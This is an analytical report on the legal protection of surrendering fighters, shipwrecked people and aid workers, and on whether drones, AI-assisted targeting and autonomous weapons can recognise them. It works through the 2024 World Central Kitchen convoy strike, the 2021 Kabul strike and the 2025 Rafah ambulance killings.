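# Failures of autonomous and AI-assisted targeting to recognise surrender, shipwreck and humanitarian personnel

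## Who may not be attacked, and how a targeting system could tell

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on people who have left the fight, such as soldiers who surrender and sailors whose ship has sunk, and on people who take no part in it, such as paramedics, rescue workers and the drivers of food convoys. Hardly any government disputes these rules. But they protect people only if the attacker recognises them as protected, and attackers now do much of their observation through drone cameras. Some armed forces also use software that proposes targets for a person to approve, and some weapons can select and strike a target with no further human action. Each of these technologies changes who or what has to interpret raised hands, a man clinging to wreckage or a charity's logo on a car roof.

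The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The official text appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral Geneva organisation whose early work led to the conventions. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they remain subject to the 1949 conventions and to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

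### People who are out of the fight

A fighter whom the enemy may no longer attack is legally *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Under Article 41 of the Protocol, this covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. In all three cases, they must also commit no hostile act and not try to escape, so a wounded man who keeps firing is still a lawful target.

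The article covers anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat, and also anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Because of the second phrase, an attacker can't comply simply by not looking. The test is what an attacker in that position ought to have noticed, which presumably depends on the light, the distance, the time available and the instruments to hand. The treaty sets no minimum standard for the instruments, but Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection.

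The customary version, Rule 47 of the ICRC's study of customary law, forbids attacks on persons "who are recognized as hors de combat" but omits the Protocol's "should be", as quoted by Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (2023). Read literally, it is a weaker rule, and a state outside the Protocol might prefer that reading. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because an attacker who must take precautions can hardly decline to check who is hors de combat. The US Defense Department's own manual calls for feasible precautions to reduce the risk to such people, according to *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, a legal backgrounder in the American online journal Just Security.

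A soldier who surrenders is not yet a prisoner of war. The ban on attack exists to cover the interval between leaving the fight and reaching the safer status of a captive, according to a commentary by the lawyer Michael Cottier quoted by the Case Matrix Network. That interval may last a minute or two when infantry take the surrender. A drone crew has nobody on the spot to take a prisoner, so a person who surrenders to a drone may stay exposed for much longer, with no fixed list of signs for showing surrender.

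### The shipwrecked

Article 8 of the Protocol defines the shipwrecked as persons, military or civilian, who are in peril at sea or in other waters after a misfortune affecting them or their vessel or aircraft, and who refrain from hostile acts. They do not have to surrender. Article 10 obliges the parties to "respect" and "protect" them. According to the ICRC's online casebook, this means not attacking, killing or ill-treating them, and taking active care that others, or the sea, do not harm them, which includes searching for survivors after an engagement.

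Article 41 does not list shipwreck, although Rule 47 names it beside unconsciousness, wounds and sickness. Just Security treats it as covered by Article 41 and applies both of that article's conditions to people in the water: they must commit no hostile act and must not try to escape. Article 8 contains only the first condition. The difference could decide whether a survivor is protected, because someone who swims for the shore or tries to right a capsized boat may be attempting to escape but is not attacking anyone.

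The US Navy's handbook also excludes troops heading ashore in a seaborne assault from the definition of shipwrecked, unless they are clearly in distress. According to the commentary to the Second Geneva Convention, quoted in Just Security, a fighter may change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. It adds that forces attacking small vessels with few people aboard are able to watch for this change and therefore must do so.

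People who design or operate sensors can learn to look for the gestures that signal surrender, but shipwrecked people may make no gesture. Their status has to be inferred from the scene, using signs such as a hull without propulsion, debris, or people in the water who are doing nothing but staying afloat.

### Humanitarian personnel and the signs they carry

The Protocol deals separately with three kinds of humanitarian worker. Medical personnel are those whom a party to the conflict assigns exclusively to medical work, which includes searching for casualties and transporting them as well as treating them. Civil defence personnel carry out rescue, fire-fighting, evacuation and similar tasks for the civilian population. Relief personnel transport and distribute supplies such as food, and under Article 71 their participation requires the approval of the party in whose territory they work. Armed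 forces must respect and protect all three groups. Customary law imposes the same duty towards relief workers, and Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Humanitarian Relief Personnel and Objects (Rules 31–32)*, find that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Intentionally attacking people engaged in humanitarian assistance is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, according to the ICRC's casebook.

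A relief worker who lacks official approval is still a civilian, and Article 50 of the Protocol requires anyone whose civilian status is in doubt to be treated as a civilian. A visible weapon does not prove that a person may be attacked. Medical teams may carry light arms to defend themselves and their patients, and may post guards. Civil defence workers may carry handguns. Relief workers, like other civilians, lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

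Medical staff identify themselves with a protective emblem, which is a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white ground. The emblem makes their protection visible, but Annex I to the Protocol, which contains the marking rules, states that those rules do not of themselves establish any right to protection. An unmarked ambulance on medical duty is therefore as immune from attack as a marked one, if the attacker can tell what it is. A hospital that never reported its position also keeps its protection under Article 12.

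The annex gives practical guidance on making an emblem easy to detect. Units should display it so that it is visible from as far away as possible, particularly from the air, and may light it at night. They should paint the red part over black primer, which helps infrared instruments to pick it out. Ambulances should show a blue light, with a recommended rate of sixty to a hundred flashes a minute. Medical ships and aircraft may carry radar transponders that send an identifying code. The diplomats who drafted and later amended these rules plainly expected that instruments, as well as people, would have to find the emblem.

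Most aid groups get little help from protective emblems. The Protocol reserves the emblem for medical and religious personnel, units and transports. Civil defence has a separate sign, a blue triangle on orange. Article 71 protects relief workers but gives them no sign. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law, describes emblems more loosely as identifying medical personnel and relief services. That is true of Red Cross and Red Crescent relief, but not of a charity that delivers meals. Such a charity usually has only its own logo, which no treaty defines and a soldier may never have seen. A thermal camera may not show the logo either, because it detects emitted heat, not colour. These groups therefore rely on deconfliction, which means giving armed forces their routes and locations in advance, and on no-strike lists, which are military databases of places and objects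 that forces must not attack.

### Four steps from a sign to a halted attack

For any of these protections to work during an attack, four things have to happen. Someone must give a sign or be in a situation that amounts to one. A sensor must register it, a person or program must interpret it correctly, and the result must reach whoever can still stop the attack.

Different legal provisions apply to different steps. Article 41's requirement that a fighter "clearly expresses" the wish to surrender concerns the sign. Its phrase "should be recognized" concerns both sensing and interpretation, since an attacker can recognise only what the instruments detect. Article 57's duty to cancel or suspend an attack concerns the last step, which people outside the field tend to overlook. Even if an aid group files its route correctly and a liaison officer understands it, the convoy is no safer if the information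 never reaches someone who can cancel or suspend the attack.

An attacker who misinterprets a situation may treat a protected person as a lawful target (a missed protection) or a lawful target as protected (a false protection). With the same information, an attacker who guards harder against one error will commit more of the other. Armies worry about false protection because enemies sometimes exploit it, even though Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing by feigning surrender. Jasutis and colleagues describe ambushes in Iraq in 2003 in which fighters pretended to surrender and then opened fire on US Marines. Afterwards, American soldiers became far more likely to shoot surrendering Iraqis who did not behave exactly as expected. A programmer who sets the threshold at which software classifies someone as surrendering faces the same choice, but makes it once, in advance, for every encounter.

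### Who performs each step

Three degrees of automation differ in who or what carries out the steps. A remotely piloted drone is flown by a person who sees the target through its cameras and decides when to fire. In AI-assisted targeting, software finds, ranks or proposes targets, which a person then approves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In every case the person in danger has to give the sign. The remaining steps are divided as follows.

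| Step | Remotely piloted drone | AI-assisted targeting | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the sign | The aircraft's cameras, live | Cameras, intercepted communications and stored records, some of them collected well before the strike | The weapon's own sensors |
| Interpreting it | The crew and their commanders | Software proposes and a person approves | A program that compares sensor data with a target profile |
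| Stopping the attack | The crew | The person who approves the target, then whoever carries out the strike | The program, or a person if someone is watching and still has a link to the weapon |

In a 2019 briefing, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, distinguished autonomous weapons from the drone strikes that armed forces were then conducting. In an autonomous weapon, sensors gather data, algorithms compare the data with profiles written beforehand, and a mechanism applies force, all without a person evaluating the sensor data. In the drone strikes, people intervened before and during every use of force.

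The categories overlap in practice, since software may propose a target that a remotely piloted drone then strikes. A list of targets records what someone knew or inferred when the software compiled it, so it cannot show that a man on the list has since been wounded or is now standing with his hands up. Someone has to look again at the moment of attack. Otherwise, the person who approved the software's proposal checked only old information.

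In the briefing, Article 36 also questions whether a program could perform the interpreting step at all. It argues that "hors de combat" is a fluid category whose application calls for judgement in concrete circumstances, and that features such as a firearm, clothing, gestures and location would not settle a person's status even in combination. This argument seems stronger for some protections than for others. Neither shipwreck nor incapacity through wounds has a standard appearance. A program might learn to detect raised hands without applying the legal concept of surrender, though it would then miss everyone who surrendered in some other way. Governments disagree about whether armed forces may lawfully use a weapon that cannot detect even raised hands.

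### Cases without AI, and attacks despite recognition

In several of the best-documented cases, people made the decision to fire, and there is no public evidence that AI played any part. In Gaza, Israeli soldiers shot three hostages carrying a white flag in December 2023, Israeli drone crews struck a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024, and Israeli troops fired on ambulances at Rafah in March 2025.

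The cases are still relevant to machines, because a program on the same aircraft would receive the same picture. Software cannot read a logo that does not appear in a thermal image. If a convoy's route never reached the drone crew, it would not have reached software on board either, unless someone had built a separate channel for it. But a program does not get tired or afraid, so it might interpret some images better than a frightened soldier or an overconfident crew. Human errors are therefore stronger evidence about machines when they arose from the sign, the sensor or the passing on of information than when they arose from judgement.

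In some cases, recognition may not have failed. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean and later fired again, killing two survivors at the wreckage. Just Security reports that members of Congress who watched the video described two unarmed men waving their arms. If the people who ordered the second strike saw and understood this, a better camera would not have prevented it.

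An attacker who should have recognised a surrender but did not has broken Article 41 of the Protocol. Under Article 85, the attack is a "grave breach", which states must prosecute, only if the attacker knew that the victim was hors de combat. A program with no category for surrender registers a human figure and proceeds, so it makes little sense to ask whether it knew. The question is then whether the people who deployed it knew that it lacked the category, and whether they had reason to expect that someone in its path would try to surrender.

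## The World Central Kitchen convoy, Gaza, April 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew fired missiles at three cars on Gaza's coast road and killed the seven aid workers inside. The seven were on a mission for World Central Kitchen (WCK), a charity that the chef José Andrés founded in 2010 to feed people in disasters and wars. They had no right to a protective emblem, so they relied on the charity's logo and on deconfliction. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) knew the charity well and had approved the mission in advance.

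The IDF's own investigators reported within three days. Australia, which lost a citizen in the attack, then appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review Israel's response. His report for the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), contains a detailed timeline. Binskin could not compel anyone to talk to him, but the IDF let him watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound.

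### The night of 1 April

WCK planned to move a shipment of food from a jetty, where it had arrived by sea, to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah in central Gaza. WCK had agreed the plan with the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), the Israeli defence ministry office that handles aid movements. Its requests to the CLA followed a template and listed the task, vehicles, route and staff, with photographs. The CLA translated approved plans and sent them to Southern Command, the military headquarters responsible for Gaza. A senior Israeli commander was at the jetty during the day.

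Eight hired trucks and two WCK cars finished loading at about 20:30 but had to wait for permission to leave, because of communication problems with the CLA and possibly an unrelated military operation nearby. WCK preferred not to travel at night, but the delay put the convoy on the road in darkness. Two drones that had been following another aid convoy, about 4 km to the east, moved across to watch the WCK convoy. The Israeli magazine *HaMakom* reported in *War Is Complex, Hamas Is a Cruel and Cynical Organisation* (2026) that the drones were of an armed type Israelis call the Zik, and that the order to fire came from an operations room at Sde Teiman, a base in southern Israel.

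The convoy stopped at a WCK reception point, where locally hired guards climbed onto the trucks. WCK barred its security staff from carrying weapons, openly or concealed. As the trucks pulled away, a guard on top of the third truck fired a gun into the air. The drone operator saw this clearly. The brigade's fire support commander, the major who directed its strikes, judged that the gunfire was consistent with a Hamas hijacking.

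The brigade's attack cell, the team that ran its strikes, told the CLA it was worried about armed men on the convoy. The CLA could not reach the convoy directly but eventually got through to WCK's headquarters in the United States. After several attempts, headquarters exchanged WhatsApp messages with a staff member who had gone ahead to the warehouse. The staff member replied that the guards had "fake guns". Headquarters told the CLA it would deal with the matter once the job was done. Binskin could not establish exact times for these messages, but they seem to have continued after the missiles hit the cars.

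At the warehouse, the trucks drove inside while the WCK cars and the guards' vehicle parked outside. For about ten minutes, fifteen to twenty people moved around the parked vehicles, and two to four of them had guns. The fire support commander and the brigade chief of staff, a reserve colonel named Nochi Mendel, classified the gunmen as Hamas. Higher command refused the brigade's request to strike the escort vehicles because the vehicles were too close to the aid convoy. The divisional commander also directed that there be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed this on to Mendel.

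As people got into the cars to leave, a drone operator reported that a WCK driver had put a gun in the front of one car. The IDF later said the object was a bag, according to the BBC's *Gaza aid convoy strike*.

The vehicles then separated. The guards drove north with the gunmen, and one drone followed them for about three minutes until up to four armed men got out and entered another warehouse. The brigade let them go. Binskin attributes this to the short time before they went indoors, whereas the BBC reports that the IDF said another aid facility was too close. The three WCK cars, which carried no gunmen, drove west to the coast and turned south towards the team's lodgings in Rafah.

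A missile hit the first car at 23:09. Two survivors moved to the second car, which the crew hit at 23:11. Two people also survived that strike and got into the third car, the only one without armour. The crew hit it at 23:13, and nobody survived. The BBC matched photographs of the wrecks with satellite images and placed the second car about 800 m south of the first, and the third about 1.6 km beyond that. Andrés says the passengers tried to call the IDF during the attack.

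Binskin thinks one person probably died in the first car, two in the second and four in the third, which implies that the cars set out with three, two and two people aboard. The dead were Saifeddin Issam Ayad Abutaha, a Palestinian driver; Zomi Frankcom, an Australian; Damian Soból, a Pole; Jacob Flickinger, a dual American and Canadian citizen; and John Chapman, James Henderson and James Kirby, British security staff from Solace Global.

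The IDF told Binskin that it had realised its mistake almost at once. His conversations with its personnel suggested that it found out about an hour later, from social media. The second account fits the BBC's finding that pictures of the bodies first appeared online just before 00:30 Israeli time, about 75 minutes after the last missile.

### Why the approved plan did not stop the attack

The IDF published its findings on 5 April in *Conclusion of the investigation of the General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism* (2024). It said that its forces did not identify the cars as WCK's, and that a commander wrongly assumed the gunmen had got into them. It also said that those who approved the strike were "convinced that they were targeting armed Hamas operatives". The IDF called the attack a grave mistake and a serious violation of its commands and standard procedures. Its chief of staff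 dismissed Mendel and the fire support commander from their posts, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command.

The IDF told Binskin that the attack cell, after hitting the first car, broke procedure by firing at the second and third without first making a new identification each time. Binskin therefore attributes one death to the misidentification and to disregard for the divisional commander's intentions, and the other six to the breach of procedure and of the rules of engagement.

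Identifying the passengers again would have mattered legally even if they had been Hamas fighters. A fighter who runs from one car to another remains a lawful target, but one left unable to defend himself by an explosion is hors de combat. The survivors were changing cars minutes after a missile strike, so there was reason to think some were badly hurt.

Strikes in the area also required the divisional commander's approval. The brigade staff decided that the situation had changed once the cars left the warehouse, and that the earlier refusal no longer applied to them. The head of the Israeli inquiry told Binskin that the staff had misinterpreted the commander's direction and made a poor decision.

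In the days before the delivery, WCK had supplied the information that could have protected its staff. The IDF's operations order mainly covered the area around the jetty, and the convoy's movements were in a separate annex that Southern Command distributed several hours later. Those details never reached the brigade or the drone operator. Binskin thinks officers who knew the plan saw the events "through a different lens" from the brigade, which was certain that the white pick-ups were Hamas vehicles. He also thinks a live link between the CLA and the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion.

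The plan itself was incomplete because it did not mention armed guards. The CLA said it would have refused a request for them. Binskin could not establish how armed men came to be on the convoy, or rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired guards from a group with links to Hamas. These facts help to explain the brigade's first suspicion, but not the attack on the cars, because the guards had driven away in a different vehicle in view of the drones.

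Deconfliction failed in other attacks in Gaza. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) covers the WCK strike and four more cases. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint held up a convoy of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) because they did not know that it had final approval. The convoy turned back without permission and met other troops, who fired warning shots. Two people died, possibly from ricochets, according to the IDF. In February 2024, two women died when troops shelled a building in Khan Yunis without the latest information showing that MSF used it. The troops were behind the building, and MSF's sign was on the front.

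Troops also seem not to have been told about the movements of two Palestine Red Crescent paramedics who were killed in January 2024. The paramedics were driving to rescue Hind Rajab, a young girl trapped in a car after Israeli fire killed relatives around her. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli liaison officials gave the rescuers a route and told them it was safe, and military lawyers allege that the officials never told the forces on the ground. The IDF has opened a criminal investigation into the case.

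In these cases, as in the WCK strike, the aid group told a liaison office, which approved the movement or knew the location, but the soldiers or officers who decided to fire did not have the information. A clearer logo on the vehicle would then be a second safeguard, provided that the attacker's instruments can show it.

There is no public evidence that AI had any role in the WCK strike. People watched the video, classified the gunmen, asked for permission and gave the order. The head of the Israeli inquiry confirmed to Binskin that only the drone operators' video was used to identify the gunmen as Hamas. If that is correct, neither Lavender, the software that Israel used to list suspected militants in Gaza, nor any other target-selection program marked these men. The drone may well have had software that keeps a camera fixed on a moving car, but such software does not classify the passengers.

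### Whether the crew could see the logo

According to the Israeli inquiry, the drone operators could not see the stickers on the cars' roofs at night. WCK disagrees. Three days after the strike, two of its executives stated in *WCK calls for independent investigation into IDF strikes* that all three cars carried its markings (Garcia and Gore, 2024). In August 2026, World Central Kitchen (2026) said that the IDF had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles during the strikes.

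Photographs prove that at least one roof had a logo, because they show it beside the hole the missile tore, but they were taken in daylight with ordinary cameras. A BBC journalist who saw drone footage at an IDF briefing thought it confirmed the military's account, but this is fairly weak evidence. The clip shown to diplomats at a briefing that day was grainy, which the DFAT report attributes to editing and transmission. The picture on the operators' screens was better. Binskin's viewing of the unedited video is stronger evidence. He treats it as a fact that the markings were not visible and recommends markers that work by day and night, though he does not describe searching the video for the logo.

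Neither Binskin nor the IDF names the camera, but a crew watching cars from a distance at night would normally use a thermal one, which detects the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. Over all wavelengths, a surface emits *εσT*⁴ of power per square metre, where *T* is its absolute temperature, *σ* is a physical constant and *ε* is its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares it with a perfect emitter. A logo on a car's roof stands out in the thermal image only if its temperature or emissivity differs from the roof's.

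A sticker or coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick and lies directly on the metal, so it soon reaches the roof's temperature. Its emissivity is also likely to be similar. Ordinary paints and plastics mostly have values of about 0.9 to 0.95 in the infrared, whatever their colour, because the pigments that make them look red or white have much less effect at the longer wavelengths the camera uses. Sunshine can create a temporary contrast by warming dark areas more than pale ones, but the missiles struck about four hours after sunset, by which time a thin steel roof would have lost that pattern.

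The remaining contrast is small but may not be zero. A roof faces the sky, which on a clear night is much colder than the ground, and a surface with a lower emissivity reflects more of that cold sky. For example, if the roof is at 17 °C, the sky radiates as if it were at −23 °C, and the logo's emissivity is 0.01 lower than the roof's, the logo would appear about 0.3 °C cooler than the roof. A good thermal camera can register that difference. But if the display spreads its shades of grey over 30 °C to show both cool roofs and warm engines, the logo would differ from the roof by only 1% of the scale. An operator looking for the logo might find it by adjusting the display, but probably would not do so while watching people with guns.

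Contrast is only half of the question, since the picture also needs enough detail. The width of ground that one pixel covers follows from similar triangles:

ground covered per pixel = range × pixel width ÷ focal length

The IDF has not published the drone's distance or lens details, so the values here are illustrative. At a range of 5 km, with 15-micrometre pixels and a 500 mm lens, each pixel covers 5,000 m × 0.000015 m ÷ 0.5 m = 0.15 m, or 15 cm. A logo 1 m across would span about 7 pixels. Drone cameras usually point down at an angle, which shortens the logo in one direction, to about 5 pixels at 45 degrees.

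The usual yardstick for such numbers is the Johnson criteria. John Johnson, a researcher at a US Army laboratory, published them in 1958 after asking observers to look at military targets through night-vision equipment. He measured how many pairs of light and dark lines, or cycles, the equipment had to resolve across the narrowest side of a target before observers succeeded half the time. One cycle needs at least two pixels. With the illustrative camera, viewed straight on, the criteria give these limits for a 1 m logo:

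| Task | Cycles | Pixels | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (something is there) | 1 | 2 | about 17 km |
| Recognition (its general class, such as a truck or a tank) | 4 | 8 | about 4.2 km |
| Identification (its exact type) | 6.4 | 13 | about 2.6 km |

At 5 km, the logo's 7 pixels would be comfortably enough for detection but slightly too few for recognition. The operator might notice a patch on the roof without being able to tell what it was. Johnson's observers were looking at vehicles and people, so his criteria are only a rough guide to emblems and lettering. The criteria also assume adequate contrast. Halving the distance would give the operator 13 pixels, but these would be of little use if they were nearly the same shade as the roof.

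The IDF's claim is plausible, and it fits the physics better than WCK's phrase "full visual clarity" does, if that phrase refers to the logo. The original video could settle the question, but the IDF has not released it.

But the arithmetic also casts doubt on the brigade's report of a gun. With the same illustrative camera, a 90 cm rifle would be 6 pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and a 40 cm bag would span about 3 pixels. A person carrying either would appear as a small warm figure with a smudge beside it. If the picture was too poor to show a logo a metre across, it was a weak basis for reporting a gun, even though a cold object in warm hands creates more contrast than a sticker on a roof. Still, the inquiry told Binskin that the IDF recognised the mistake the next morning, after studying the video. Some of the evidence against the gun was therefore in the picture, and the error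 lay at least partly in interpreting it.

Binskin recommended better visual markers for day and night, assured real-time communication between aid groups and the CLA, and a way for aid groups to share their GPS positions with the IDF. The IDF described to him new rules on approving strikes, briefings for deploying troops and a joint coordination cell, but no thermal markings. Thermal markings present only a modest technical obstacle, since armies already fit their own vehicles with panels that show up in thermal cameras, and engineers have tried to design emblems on the same principle. Sharing GPS positions would also avoid relying on cameras, although aid groups would have to trust the IDF with them.

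### Whether a visible logo would have changed the decision

How much a WCK logo would have shown depends on what the brigade believed about the cars, which the IDF has described in two ways. According to its 2024 statement, the forces did not connect the cars with WCK. Its 2026 statement puts more weight on the belief that Hamas had taken over the convoy. A logo would be strong evidence that the cars were not Hamas's own, but almost no evidence against a hijacking, because hijacked WCK cars would have logos too.

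In a hypothetical case, an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the cars are Hamas's own, a 30% chance that they are hijacked WCK cars and a 10% chance that aid workers are driving them. Seeing the logo rules out the first possibility. The other two are still in a ratio of three to one, so the chance of aid workers rises from 10% to 25%. If the officer instead starts out thinking there is a 90% chance of hijacking and a 10% chance of aid workers, seeing the logo changes neither.

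A 25% chance would still be a very good reason not to fire, because people must be treated as civilians in case of doubt. The divisional commander's direction also protected the convoy, but the brigade staff persuaded themselves that the cars had left it and were no longer covered. That interpretation would have been much harder to defend with three charity logos on the screen, whoever was driving. A visible logo would therefore probably have improved the passengers' chances, mainly by giving somebody a reason to ask for approval again. It would not have removed the belief that there were gunmen in the cars. Binskin thinks this belief was probably strengthened by confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

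An American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that this bias can lead to a mistaken attack even in daylight. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. He gave colleagues lifts, made stops for work and loaded containers of water to take home. The people watching mistook his errands for part of a bomb plot and the containers for explosives. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children, in the courtyard of their home.

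The US military at first defended the strike and admitted its mistake in September. Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found confirmation bias, breakdowns in communication and errors in execution, but no violation of the law of war. He also found that the video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the missile struck. The Pentagon punished nobody. There is no public account of AI playing a part in the decision.

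Ahmadi's car had no emblem, and his employer had no arrangement with the strike team that would have identified him, so in those respects he had less protection than the WCK workers. However, the Americans could see much better because they were watching in daylight, and they had hours to reconsider. Even a sharper camera would not have shown them what was in the containers. In both cases, observers mistook ordinary objects for weapons once they had decided what kind of people they were watching.

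### The decision not to prosecute

On 19 August 2026, the IDF announced that it would not open a criminal investigation into the WCK strike. Military prosecutors found "serious failures" in the assessment that Hamas was in the cars, but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Military Advocate General, Itay Offir, left the decision to the chief military prosecutor because Offir had previously worked with Mendel.

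In its 2026 statement, the IDF stresses the presence of armed guards, whom WCK had not cleared with the military, and leaves out its earlier finding that the strikes violated orders and procedures. It does not mention the logos or the refused request to strike at the warehouse. It also cites the cars' departure from the agreed route as one reason for the mistake. The head of the Israeli inquiry had told Binskin that investigators discovered the change of route only later, and that it had played no part. Binskin concluded that the turn towards Rafah was also irrelevant, because the brigade had already decided to attack.

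According to the same statement, IDF personnel spent part of the half-hour before the strike trying to contact WCK to verify that the people in the cars were not its staff. The IDF presents this as a sign of care, but it also suggests they were unsure who was in the cars. The attack cell itself had raised the matter with the CLA, so at least some of those involved in the attack knew it was unresolved, and the brigade fired before it had an answer.

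Britain, Canada and Australia jointly called the decision "shameful" (Chatelle, 2026, *Israel slammed for closing probe*), and Poland summoned Israel's ambassador. WCK repeated its demand for an independent commission because it does not believe the IDF can credibly investigate itself. Legal Action Worldwide argued in *Gaza* (2026) that the attacks could be war crimes of intentionally attacking humanitarian personnel and civilians. It quoted Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, who pointed out that even if the first strike was an error, two more followed.

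Brian Cox, a former US Army lawyer, defended the decision in an interview with The Jerusalem Post (2026). He said the personnel committed no war crime if they believed they were attacking Hamas fighters. He argued that recklessness is not enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, because the states that negotiated it in 1998 rejected proposals to include recklessness. He also argued that the officers were right to consider what they knew of Hamas's methods as well as the video.

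Cox's main point is serious, and it would also apply to the second and third missiles if the crew still believed that Hamas fighters were in the cars. But it addresses only war crimes. The state is still responsible if an honest mistake breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. Israeli prosecutors could also bring a case for disobeying orders or rules of engagement without proving unlawful killing, according to the DFAT report. The IDF had announced in 2024 that the strikes violated its commands. Cox replies that militaries prosecute such violations only when they are egregious. Whether this one was egregious depends on what the officers said to each other during the four-minute attack.

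"I'm not sorry for what I did," Mendel told the Australian broadcaster ABC, as quoted by Zhang (2026) in *Israeli Commander Says He's "Not Sorry" For Ordering WCK Strike*. According to *İsrailli albay* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, he gave the interview in October 2025, ten months before it was published, and said that he had not meant to kill WCK staff. Andrés (2026), in *José Andrés' New Message on the IDF Strike*, replied that there had been clear orders not to fire on his team, and called for the release of all video and audio. The order that Binskin describes was broader, concerning strikes around humanitarian convoys, but it should have had the same effect.

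The audio is probably the most important evidence still missing. Australia asked for it several times on behalf of Frankcom's family but had not received it by August 2026, as Wong said in InDaily Queensland's *No apology from Israeli ambassador over killed Australian aid worker* (2026). The silent video that Binskin watched shows people moving from one damaged car to the next, but it cannot show whether anyone in the operations room asked who they were.

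## The ambulances at Rafah, March 2025

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers lying in ambush near Rafah, in southern Gaza, killed 15 medics and rescue workers. Eight belonged to the Palestine Red Crescent Society, six to Gaza's Civil Defence and one to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Most of their vehicles were ambulances with flashing lights, and the soldiers were no more than about 50 m away. The World Central Kitchen cars, by contrast, had been marked only with stickers, which a distant drone crew may well have been unable to see at night.

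### The order of events

The most detailed reconstruction is Earshot and Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026). Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a three-dimensional model of the site. Earshot, a non-profit that analyses sound, used recordings to work out where the soldiers were. Both interviewed the two surviving paramedics. The army's version comes from an inquiry led by Yoav Har-Even, a reserve major general. *Admitting ‘errors,’ IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers*, by the Times of Israel's military correspondent, Emanuel Fabian, sets out the inquiry's timeline.

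At about 2:30, a reconnaissance unit of the Golani Brigade took up position beside a road out of Tel al-Sultan, a district of Rafah that the army was about to encircle. At 3:52 the Red Crescent sent two ambulances to the site of a nearby airstrike. One drove into the ambush within about five minutes. The soldiers opened fire, killed two of the crew and captured the third, a volunteer named Munther Abed. According to an Israel National News report on the inquiry's findings, the soldiers had seen blinking blue and red lights and mistaken the ambulance for a Hamas police car.

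The soldiers questioned Abed on the spot and wrongly concluded that he belonged to Hamas. *Israeli troops shot at Gaza aid workers from 'point-blank range'* (van der Merwe, Sky News, 2025) reports that, according to inquiry documents obtained by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, the questioner spoke no Arabic. The army told Sky News that an Arabic speaker had questioned him.

Meanwhile, the other ambulance finished its work and went to look for the missing one. Its crew found the wreck at 4:39, saw a leg under it and radioed for help. A third ambulance drove past at 5:01 without noticing it. Neither ambulance seems to have come under fire. These two and another Red Crescent ambulance met at a roundabout, where a Civil Defence ambulance and fire engine joined them. All five vehicles pulled up near the wreck at 5:08, within 19 seconds of one another. The soldiers began shooting at 5:09, as the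 crews got out and walked towards it. They killed twelve people, and only the paramedic Asaad al-Nasasra survived.

The soldiers then shot the driver of a UN pick-up. The army says this happened at 5:18, but al-Nasasra remembers it happening after sunrise, which was at 5:42. The UN lost contact with the vehicle at 6:00. Gunfire stopped a UN minibus at about 6:05, but its driver escaped. Later that morning, troops buried the bodies in sand and crushed the vehicles with a bulldozer.

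The evidence about markings and lights is better for some vehicles than for others:

| Vehicle | Markings and lights | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First ambulance | Red Crescent vehicle; emergency lights on until the gunfire put them out | Abed's testimony; the inquiry also describes blinking lights |
| Fire engine | Civil Defence vehicle; emergency lights flashing | Phone video |
| Second ambulance | Red Crescent markings; emergency lights flashing | Phone video |
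| Civil Defence ambulance | Red Crescent markings, according to Earshot and Forensic Architecture; emergency lights flashing | Phone video |
| Ambulance carrying the man who filmed | Red Crescent markings; emergency lights on | Phone video, mostly from inside; Abed's testimony |
| Last ambulance in the convoy | Red Crescent markings; emergency lights on | Testimony only, because it was behind the camera |
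| UN pick-up | UN markings | Al-Nasasra's testimony; the inquiry accepts that soldiers recognised it |

### The army's changing account

On 28 March the army said its soldiers had fired on ambulances and fire trucks after identifying them as "suspicious vehicles". Three days later, a spokesman wrote that several "uncoordinated" vehicles had advanced suspiciously on the troops "without headlights or emergency signals". The army also said nine of the dead were militants.

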